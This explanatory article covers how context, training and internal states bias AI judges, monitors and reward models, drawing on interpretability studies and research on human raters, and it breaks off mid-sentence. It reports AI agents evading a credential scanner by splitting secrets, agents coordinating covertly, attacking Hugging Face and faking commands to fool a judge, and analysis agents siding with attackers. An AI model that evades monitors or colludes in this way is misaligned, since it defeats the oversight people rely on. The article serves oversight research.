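# How internal states bias AI judges, monitors and reward models

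## AI judges, monitors and reward models, and what their internal states are

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies something another AI system has produced. Developers use judges to grade test answers, to monitor AI agents (models that act on a computer, for example by running commands) and to produce the scores used to train new models. A good judge bases its verdict on the grading standard and the item under review, which may be an answer, essay, action or transcript. In practice, the verdict also depends on internal states that come from whatever else the judge has read and from habits it learned in training. Contamination occurs when one of these states changes the verdict on an item it has no relevance to.

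AI judges are one response to the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the term: making effective use of limited human oversight in training (Amodei et al., 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs (Bowman et al., 2022). Human reviewers can therefore lack either time or ability, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both problems. An agent may act faster than a person can review, or work in a field the reviewer does not know. A second model can read as fast as the agent writes, and may know the field.

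One elaborate proposal is debate, in which models argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Another, recursive reward modelling, stacks learned evaluators in a hierarchy that ultimately relies on human judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that techniques like debate might not scale to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Simpler kinds of AI feedback are much more widely used. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model gives feedback based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment.

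### What each role reads and returns

In testing, a judge reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score, a label or a preference. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) treats such a judge as a function that takes a question and two answers and returns a probability for each possible verdict. The verdicts contribute to leaderboards and release decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test suites alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing. When a test calls for free text, a model often grades the answers because no answer key covers every possible response.

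A monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode that shows why a monitor needs to read more than single actions. A scanner had blocked an agent's command because it contained a login credential. The agent split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them at runtime, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the agent's entire trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. By October the company had several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order as classifiers that read the agent's activations, a model-based reviewer,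 an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and turns them into a number, which goes straight into the training of another model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual design. Engineers take a language model and replace its final word-choosing step with a calculation that maps the last layer to one number, r. They train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, on the assumption that

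P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A newer design, the generative reward model, writes out which of two responses is better, and the training program often takes the probability of the word naming the winner as the reward.

What a bias does depends on where the verdict goes. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the group:

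A = (r − μ) / s,

where μ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. Suppose some state makes the reward model half a point harsher on every response in the group. The mean drops by half a point too, A comes out the same, and the harshness does no damage. If the state takes half a point off only some of the responses, A changes, and so does what the new model learns. An alarm with a fixed threshold lacks this protection, since a uniform shift of half a point can silence it or set it off everywhere.

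### From text to verdict

A program builds a judge's input by joining several pieces of text: instructions, a rubric, perhaps some background or earlier verdicts, the item to be judged, and a request for a verdict in a set format. Everything except the item is context. The rubric lists the criteria. If each criterion gets its own score, the total is typically a weighted sum of the scores, as in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

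The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's list, using the lists of the tokens before it. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. At the end of the text, the model converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every token that could come next, and the verdict comes from those probabilities.

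A judge's probabilities can therefore change without changing its printed verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.4 and 5 a probability of 0.1, its most likely rating is 3 and its expected rating is 3.6. If a change in the context then moves 0.2 of probability from 4 to 3, the expected rating falls to 3.4, but a program that prints the most likely rating still prints 3.

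A judge's verdict takes shape before the last layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram copied activations from one run of a judge into another, a technique called patching, and looked for the earliest layer at which the swap reliably flipped the verdict. In judges that compare two answers, the median such layer was 58 per cent of the way through the model. The verdict could be read directly from the activations only at about 91 per cent. In judges that score a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth. Feldhus and colleagues found a compatible pattern in five open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Different judging tasks shared a core of components in the middle and later layers, and separate components near the end turned the result into a rating or a label. That last stage is fragile. For example, one of the five, Gemma-3-12B, gave two matching descriptions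 of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, and answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These five models are small by current standards, so the exact layout may not hold for the judges that large companies run.

Every layer draws on all the earlier tokens, so anything earlier in the text can alter the verdict. The architecture does not separate the rubric from an irrelevant email or from the judge's own previous score. An instruction to ignore a passage is just more text and does not remove the passage from the computation. Order also matters, because tokens can influence only the tokens that come after them. A passage can therefore change how the model represents the item being judged only if it comes before the item, though a passage after the item can still affect the verdict.

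Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning becomes part of the text too. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the final verdict token in such a judge only transcribes a commitment already made in the reasoning. A context that biases the opening lines of the reasoning can settle the verdict well before the judge reaches it.

Each call to a model starts from the text it receives, and activations from earlier calls don't carry over. If a judge fails nine essays and a program sends it the tenth in a new call, it grades the tenth without any information about the first nine. If the program instead keeps all ten in one conversation, or includes a summary of the earlier grades, the nine failures become part of the context for the tenth.

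Training, by contrast, affects every later call because it changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer computes. A judge that has learned in training to be lenient will be lenient even in a new call with no earlier context.

An internal state, such as a leaning towards "no", is the part of a judge's activations that could affect how it judges many different items. It may come from the context, training or text that an adversary has planted. The term does not imply that the judge feels anything.

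### Directions, probes and steering

At each layer, a token's activations are thousands of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as an emotion concept or a tendency to give low scores.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, show how to find one. They took answers to test questions and made second versions that differed only in some surface cue, for example an added note that 87 per cent of reviewers had found the response unhelpful. They ran the judge on both versions and recorded the activations at the final token in every layer. For pairs where the score had moved clearly, they subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average of those differences, scaled to a length of one, is an estimate of the bias direction. (They also tried five other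 estimators, some of which look for the boundary between the two groups of points.)

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers fit it to activations from items with known labels, without changing the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6 per cent of the time, which is below chance, while probes on their activations reached 84.6 per cent. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. This suggests they had learned more than that the shorter answer tends to win on this benchmark.

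Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that one can decode some information from a judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Their evidence supports the first two claims but does not establish the third, so it does not show that the judges "knew" the right answer and failed to give it.

Testing causal influence requires an intervention, and the most common one is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

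h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α is a number that sets the strength of the push. The result, h′, replaces h, and the remaining layers run on it. A positive α pushes the judge towards the property and a negative α pushes it away. If v has length one, α alone sets the size of the push. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a fair test also tries random directions of the same size, as Xu and colleagues did for scoring biases.

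Probes and steering require access to a model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone has it for open-weight models, but outside users of a closed model see only text. They can still vary the context and check whether the verdict changes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 left each other messages in a shared software cache. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher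 from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

The agents wrongly believed that an AI judge would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, and they worked hard on ways to fool it. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, though all the faked commands it found were small trials and easy to spot.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 of API credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

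METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript". In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocuous description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the write-up may have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was in fact the message board the agents were using to coordinate the attack.

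Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. METR worried, among other things, that reading the transcripts might have given an analysis agent the idea of colluding.

METR was running an investigation, not a controlled experiment, and its observations have more than one possible explanation. The attackers' reasoning may have swayed the analysts as they read it. Training may have made Sol charitable towards agents in general, or Sol may just have been poor at a hard task. METR reports that better prompts helped somewhat, and believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

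AI auditors do fairly well under calmer conditions. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80 per cent of the cases where an agent hid its abilities. If agents hid their abilities in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, an auditor with those rates would catch 80 and wrongly flag 495. These averages also don't show whether an auditor would have reached a different verdict on a particular transcript if it had read something else first.

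## What makes a judgment contaminated

A judgment is contaminated if context that carries no information about the criterion changes the distribution of verdicts on the same item. Suppose a judge gives an essay 4 out of 5 in a new call, then gives it 3 when an angry email about a lost parcel is placed before it. The email contains no information about the essay's quality, so if the difference persists over many repetitions, the judgment is contaminated.

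Write x for the item, Y for the verdict, and θ for whatever the rubric asks about, such as whether an answer is correct. Two contexts c and c′ are equally informative if

P(θ | x, c) = P(θ | x, c′),

which means that an ideal reader of the item would reach the same conclusion about θ in either. A judge is contaminated if its verdicts differ all the same:

P(Y | x, c) ≠ P(Y | x, c′).

Running this test requires first deciding what θ is. Both contexts must also contain the same rubric, because changing the rubric changes θ.

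Training can also leave a judge in a state that is irrelevant to the item it is judging. If the state is present in every context, comparing contexts will miss it. Detecting it then requires comparing two versions of the model that differ only in the suspected training.

### Separability

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, state a stricter condition. To save money, programs often put many items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. An item's context then consists of its position, the other items and their order. A grader is separable if

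Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′)

for every item i and all its contexts. (Their judges always write the most probable token, so Y is one verdict and not a distribution.) Decisions can be separable when scores are not. If the pass mark is 3, a move from 4 to 5 changes the score and leaves the decision alone.

The condition includes the "no interference" assumption from causal inference, which is that one patient's outcome does not depend on whether another patient got the treatment. Nothing in a language model enforces this assumption. *Judged in Company* found that the texts of other items and the judge's own earlier verdicts can both sway its verdict on an item.

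If an item passes in a share p of random contexts, the decisions it gets in two independently drawn contexts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 18 per cent for an item that passes in 90 per cent of contexts and 50 per cent for one that passes in half of them. Its average over all items is the expected flip rate, which is zero only if the decisions are separable.

A low flip rate between contexts does not rule out contamination, because all the contexts may bias the judge in the same direction. An item could pass in 95 per cent of batches but fail when the judge reads it alone. Xie and Alanwar therefore also compare each batched decision with the judge's decision on that item alone.

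Accuracy is a poor substitute for either comparison. Let e₁ and e₂ be a judge's error rates in two contexts and e₁₂ the share of items it gets wrong in both. For pass-or-fail decisions, the flip rate is

F = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

A judge with an error rate of 20 per cent in both contexts could flip on none of the items or on 40 per cent of them. A developer who looks only at accuracy could not tell these two cases apart.

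### Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correction

The term "contamination" comes from psychology. In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke defined mental contamination as an unwanted judgment, emotion or behaviour that results from "unconscious or uncontrollable" mental processing (quoted in MacCoun, 1998). *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race affected her impression, but she has no access to the mental process that produced it.

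Two parts of this definition do not carry over to AI judges. Whether an influence is unwanted depends on the rubric and the people who set it, not on the judge's wishes. It also doesn't matter whether the judge is aware of the influence. A judge that marks the essay down because of the email is equally contaminated whether or not its written reasoning mentions the email.

Wilson and Brekke also describe what a person needs to correct a contaminated judgment. As Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) summarise in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, the person must notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust.

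There is some evidence that models can sometimes notice influences on their own activations. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, sometimes did and could name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Both models are now old, and the ability seems to depend heavily on how researchers elicit it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 84 per cent with better prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes fine-tuning by Rivera and Africa that raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, although the models identified the concept only 71.2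 per cent of the time.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that a model can register an injection without knowing its content. A judge with only that ability would not know whether to correct its score up or down. The experiments also use an artificial injection that appears nowhere in the text, whereas a judge can read a stray email and so knows it is there. But the judge may still be unable to observe the email's effect on its score, just as Ms Green knew the candidate's race but could not observe its effect on her.

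An instruction to be fair can substitute for wanting to correct the bias, but it may achieve little. MacCoun describes experiments by Lord and colleagues on people who favoured studies that supported their own views. Asking them how they would have rated the same study if it had found the opposite helped, but telling them to be unbiased did not. Kenyon and Beaulac warn that people who ask themselves whether they are being fair can become more confident in a biased judgment.

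The hardest part of correcting for a bias is judging its direction and size. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Wilson and Brekke survey experiments that warned people about a bias. The warning removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who are thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder, but when they realise that something arbitrary made them think about it, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

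A judge told to disregard the email could overcorrect in the same way, and within that call it has no record of the score it would have given without the email. The program that calls the judge can get that score by sending the essay without the email in a new call. Ms Green can't do the same, because she has already met the candidate. The program can then adjust the first score with simple arithmetic or discard it. So a judge is badly placed to correct itself, but a developer who can rerun it has most of what Wilson and Brekke's conditions require.

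### Noise, severity and other faults

Judges can be unreliable without being contaminated. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides unwanted variation between human judgments into three kinds. Level noise is a difference between judges in average harshness. Pattern noise arises when judges rank the same cases differently, for instance because one is especially hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may sentence the same case differently when she is tired or in a bad mood. In one study of criminal sentencing, where the average sentence was seven years, the total noise was large enough that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average in the same case.

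Language models only partly fit Sibony and Sunstein's claim that algorithms are noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. Many judges draw their verdicts at random from their probabilities, and even those that always pick the most probable token can vary slightly with how a server groups its calculations. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) measured the effect of random sampling in three small judges that scored German-to-English translations. The standard deviation across single samples was 0.072 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.346 for Llama-3.1-8B. A majority vote over five samples reduced Llama's only to 0.274.

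The larger problem is that "the same inputs" has to include the context. The text before an item can differ from one call to the next, and it can affect a model's verdict much as mood affects a human judge's. Contamination therefore most resembles occasion noise. Unlike random variation, however, it has a cause that one can identify and remove, and if it shifts verdicts in the same direction every time, it is a bias.

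*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) puts several of these components into one equation, for judges that choose between answers A and B:

logit(p) = aq + b + δ + κ + ε

Here p is the probability the judge gives to A, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The underlying preference for A over B on this item is q, and a is how strongly this judge responds to it. The judge's fixed lean is b. A change to the prompt has an effect δ common to all judges and an extra effect κ on this one. The remainder is ε. If the change carries no information about the answers, contamination is δ + κ.

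If a judge has a = 1 and b = 0, and a stray email makes δ + κ equal to −1, then, ignoring ε, the probability of choosing A falls from 0.62 to 0.38 on a close item with q = 0.5, which flips the decision, but only from 0.95 to 0.88 on a clear item with q = 3, which does not. MacCoun cites a similar idea about juries, proposed by Kalven and Zeisel in 1966, that personal sentiment is most likely to influence jurors when the evidence is ambiguous.

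A judge can be severe without being contaminated. If it marks every essay half a point too low, whatever else it has read, it has a large b and no δ or κ. Comparing its scores with trusted human scores will reveal this error, but comparing its scores across contexts will not.

Incompetence is also different from contamination. A judge that cannot follow a proof will misjudge it with or without the email. The two faults can occur together, since a judge that finds an item hard has weaker grounds for either verdict, so a small influence may decide it.

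Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, overlaps with contamination. If a student's friend writes "I love this essay" above the text and the score goes up, sycophancy has probably contaminated the judgment. The same remark from an experienced examiner is evidence about the essay, so a judge may reasonably give it some weight.

A deceptive judge assesses an item one way and reports another. MacCoun similarly distinguishes fraud in people, a conscious effort to distort the evidence, from biases that operate without intent. The two can be hard to tell apart from verdicts alone. A monitor may approve bad actions by copies of itself deliberately or because it has become more trusting of them, and in both cases its verdict changes with the agent's identity. Distinguishing deception from bias requires evidence about the judge's actual assessment. A probe that can decode the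 right answer is not sufficient evidence, because the judge may not have used that information.

Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for a separate problem, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores.

### Whether "internal state" adds anything

Saying that an internal state caused the contamination explains nothing if "internal state" means any change in the model's activations. A language model can respond to text only through its activations, so if the email changed the verdict, it must have changed the activations too. The same is true of anything else in the prompt that affects the verdict, including the rubric, the essay and even a comma.

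The substantive claim has four parts, any of which could be false: the email produces a compact state, such as a leaning towards low scores; that state affects many different items; it outlasts its cause; and altering it directly changes verdicts.

Neuroscientists have had trouble with the term too, and *Internal State* calls its definition "fluid and ill-defined", but they do have clear cases. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* describes a small group of neurons, called pC1, in female fruit flies. When the researchers activated these neurons, the flies' receptivity to males, responses to courtship song and aggression changed for minutes, outlasting the stimulation. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* reports that Anderson and Adolphs include persistence and generalisation among the basic features of emotion. In the fly experiment, the strongest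 activation made females more receptive, while slightly weaker activation, after a delay, biased them towards aggression, so such a state should not be thought of as varying only in intensity.

Language models may have something comparable. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical symbols, a task in which no single token records the total. A simple probe could read the running count from the activations of six open-weight models. Changing the count along the probe's direction at the final token almost never changed the answer. But when they replaced the activations of the last few items with those from another sequence, the other sequence's count carried forward. The same kind of edit altered the state in an object-tracking task, even though the model could still read the original text. So a model can carry a running summary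 that can be altered directly, although the summary may be spread over several tokens and changing it along a probe's direction may have no effect. These experiments did not test whether a model can carry a leaning in the same way.

Persistence is harder to establish in a language model than in a fly because the email stays in the prompt, whereas the fly's stimulation ends. The judge may simply be attending to the email again whenever it writes a verdict. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In eight models, researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the dialogue passage that introduced a needed value. Accuracy fell from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent, while blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. This fits a model that attends back to the text, but it does not exclude a carried state, because tokens that cannot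 attend to a passage cannot form a state from it either. A sharper test would let the tokens just after the email attend to it, block all later tokens from doing so, and check whether the verdict still shifted.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour carries over from one question to the next. They treated a conversation as a chain with two states, a behaviour such as refusal being present or absent, and added the probabilities of staying in each state. The sum is 1 if behaviour doesn't depend on the previous turn. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, their three open-weight models had an average probability of 0.90 of refusing again after a refusal and 0.67 of complying again after complying, for a sum of 1.57. The sum tended to be larger when the activations for the two states were further apart. Carry-over weakened when successive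 questions were on unrelated topics, so if an internal state is involved, it is not a general one that affects every item.

There is also a simpler explanation for some of this, which is that the conversations placed similar questions next to each other. Even a model with no memory would then produce runs of refusals, because a question similar to one it has just refused is likely to deserve refusal too. Shuffling the questions would break up these runs. The calculations cannot distinguish this from a true effect of history, but a test that kept the question fixed and changed only what came before it would.

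Whether a compact internal state carries the bias matters mostly for remedies. If many different contexts produce the same state, one probe might detect all of them and one correction might undo them. Experiments that directly steer judges provide evidence about this. If the judge instead processes the email afresh for each verdict, the remedy is to remove the email. The definition of contamination applies in both cases because it refers only to items, contexts and verdicts.

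### Hard cases

A monitor that has just seen an agent lie may raise an alarm over an odd-looking file transfer by the same agent that it would otherwise have let pass. The lie is evidence about the agent, so its effect on the monitor's judgment need not be contamination. If 1 agent in 100 is working against its user, and such an agent is four times as likely as an honest one to make this kind of transfer, the monitor should put the probability of a hostile agent at about 4 per cent from the transfer alone. If the lie has already raised the probability to 20 per cent, the transfer should raise it to 50 per cent. MacCoun calls the human version of this "skeptical processing", in which a person reads the evidence without bias but starts from a different prior probability or demands a different standard of proof.

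The alarm would be contaminated if the liar was an unrelated agent whose transcript happened to be in the same prompt, or if the monitor's only task was to say whether the transfer included a certain file. Overreaction to a relevant lie is less clear-cut. The monitor may see the transfer as stranger than it is because of the lie, then add its suspicion of the agent, counting the lie twice. MacCoun concludes that people are often biased in judging how much new evidence proves. The definition above does not cover this overreaction, since the two contexts are not equally informative. Measuring it requires an estimate of how far the verdict should have moved.

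If a funder asks a judge to choose the best three of twenty proposals, each verdict should depend on the other nineteen, so separability should fail. The order of the proposals does not affect which three are best, so a choice that changes with the order is contaminated. If the funder instead asks whether each proposal meets a fixed standard, the other nineteen should not affect the verdict either. They might help the judge interpret a vague standard, though, and in Xie and Alanwar's experiments batching improved the larger judges' agreement with human labels on one task. A developer who wants that benefit could show the judge the same few examples before every proposal, so that none gains or loses from its neighbours.

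In the last case, an answer flatters the reader, so the irrelevant influence is inside the item being judged. Removing the flattery would make it a different answer, so a judge that rewards the flattery is not contaminated in the sense used here. The judge is still biased if the rubric asks only about correctness, and biases of this type can be large. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that a test of sentiment changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance in five current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Any such test needs to control for wording. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that informal or untidy text was enough to flip verdicts. Colloquial fillers flipped about 2 per cent of verdicts for a GPT judge and 12 per cent for a Llama judge.

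Whether tone counts as part of the item depends on how the developer defines it. When a monitor judges a single command, the agent's cheerful commentary around the command is context, and a verdict that changes because of the cheerfulness alone is contaminated. METR's analysis agents judged whole transcripts, so the attackers' reassuring descriptions of their own actions were part of the item.

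## What research on human raters found

For about a century, psychologists have studied how irrelevant factors influence human raters, mostly people who graded soldiers, employees and students. Several of their findings suggest what might go wrong with an AI judge. Some of the famous findings have held up badly, for reasons that matter when designing tests of AI models.

### Halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that when army officers rated their men on traits such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the scores for different traits were too closely correlated. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives figures for one rater who scored 137 aviation cadets. Traits that should have been largely separate correlated at .51, .58 and .64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The textbook's explanation, known as the halo effect, is that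 a judge who likes a man tends to rate him high on every favourable ability, and a judge who dislikes him rates him low on all of them.

High correlations between trait ratings are weak evidence of rater error on their own. An officer who leads well may really be more intelligent than average, so part of the halo effect may reflect a real relationship between the traits. Researchers can't separate that part from error using the ratings alone; they need an independent measure of each trait.

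### Mood

Schwarz and Clore published the best-known experiments on mood and judgment in 1983 and retold them in *Mood as Information* (2003). In the first, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, wrote a vivid description of a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that those students had felt elated, and told a control group nothing.

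Sad participants rated their lives lower, but the effect shrank when they could blame the room for their mood and grew when they believed the room should have cheered them up. Happy participants showed no such pattern. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people ask themselves how they feel about the thing they are judging and mistake their existing mood for a reaction to it. They stop relying on the mood once they have a reason to think it irrelevant. The result is hard to explain with the leading theory at the time, that a sad mood lowers ratings by bringing other sad memories to mind, because blaming the room did not remove the memory of the sad event the students had just spent many minutes describing.

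In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People said they were more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked what the weather was like.

The weather result has not replicated well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, notes that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the usual gap between people who married and people who were widowed in the past year. He reads an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as showing an effect of basically zero. Lucas and Lawless found no effect in a sample of a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Some other survey analyses report higher satisfaction on very sunny days, but an effect near 1.7 points would be hard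 to miss in samples this large. Simonsohn adds that the failure to replicate does not refute the theory of mood as information, because the surveys did not measure mood and ordinary weather may hardly change it.

Other studies of mood have had mixed results. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies of people in their natural moods, with 202, 1,065 and 524 participants. People judged events that matched their mood to be more likely, so a happy person thought good weather more likely than an unhappy person did. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers successfully induced good and bad moods, but people's reports on their working conditions, health and personality barely changed. The researchers caution that this may hold only for neutrally worded questions.

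A mood can also shift a judgment in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room gave their lives as a whole lower ratings (assimilation) but gave their housing higher ratings (contrast), presumably because almost any dormitory looked good by comparison. Knowing that a rater is in a bad mood is therefore not enough to tell which way to correct a score.

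Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, published in 1995, predicts that mood has little influence on a judgment when a person retrieves a ready-made answer or is pursuing a fixed goal, and more when the person relies on a quick impression or has to build an answer from many pieces of information. Less intuitively, it predicts that thinking longer about an unusual case can increase the influence of mood, because mood can affect what the person remembers and how they interpret the case at each extra step. If something similar holds for AI judges, writing out their reasoning before a verdict will not necessarily protect the verdict from bias.

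Mood may affect the quality of ratings as well as their level. In Robert Sinclair's 1988 experiments on performance appraisal, people in a low mood showed less of a halo effect and rated more accurately than people in a good mood. Outside the laboratory, Eren and Mocan found that judges ruled more harshly after their college football team had lost. A low mood can therefore make one rater more careful and another just harsher, and it would be impossible to tell which from an average score.

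### Earlier cases

Raters also compare. Allen Parducci's range-frequency model, from 1965, describes how people place an item on a scale after seeing a set of items. It is usually written as

J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the set, F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w sets how much the range counts, often about one half.

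An essay worth 60 points, marked in a batch that runs from 20 to 80, has an R of 40/60, or 0.67. If it also beats 70 per cent of the other essays, J is 0.68 with w at 0.5. In a batch that runs from 50 to 100, where the same essay beats only 10 per cent of the others, R falls to 0.20 and J to 0.15. This is a large bias if the marker is meant to apply a fixed standard.

A rater's previous decision can also affect the next one. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, for reasons unrelated to merit. The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had just granted one. Umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one.

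Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people expect random sequences to alternate more often than such sequences really do. A judge who has approved three claims in a row begins to feel that a fourth approval would be suspicious, although the merits of the claims are unrelated. Chen and colleagues found the effect stronger after longer streaks, between similar cases, between cases close together in time, among less experienced decision makers and where incentives for accuracy were weak. They could not completely rule out the alternative explanation that a strong case makes the next one look weaker. It is hard to tell from court records whether the earlier verdict or the earlier case itself causes the effect, because strong claims usually get favourable verdicts.

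### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous and most disputed study of sequence effects. It covered 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole requests, that eight experienced Israeli judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a morning snack and lunch. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

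Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire a judge, who then chooses the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took more work, lasting 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. When the analysis included both elapsed time and the number of cases heard, only the number of cases predicted the outcome. The researchers did not measure hunger, which popular accounts of the study focus on, and said that their data could not test its effect directly.

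All of this depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the two were related. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to win anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

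Glöckner objects to the size of the effect. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. A study of mental depletion with 2,142 participants in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Courtrooms may be more tiring than laboratories, but the gap is hard to explain.

He then simulated a judge who makes no errors at all. The judge hears cases in random order, 36 per cent of which deserve to succeed, and stops for a break when the next case looks too long for the time remaining. Suppose five minutes are left. Only 12 per cent of the deserving cases would fit, because those take longer, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Among the cases this judge would still start, the share that succeed is

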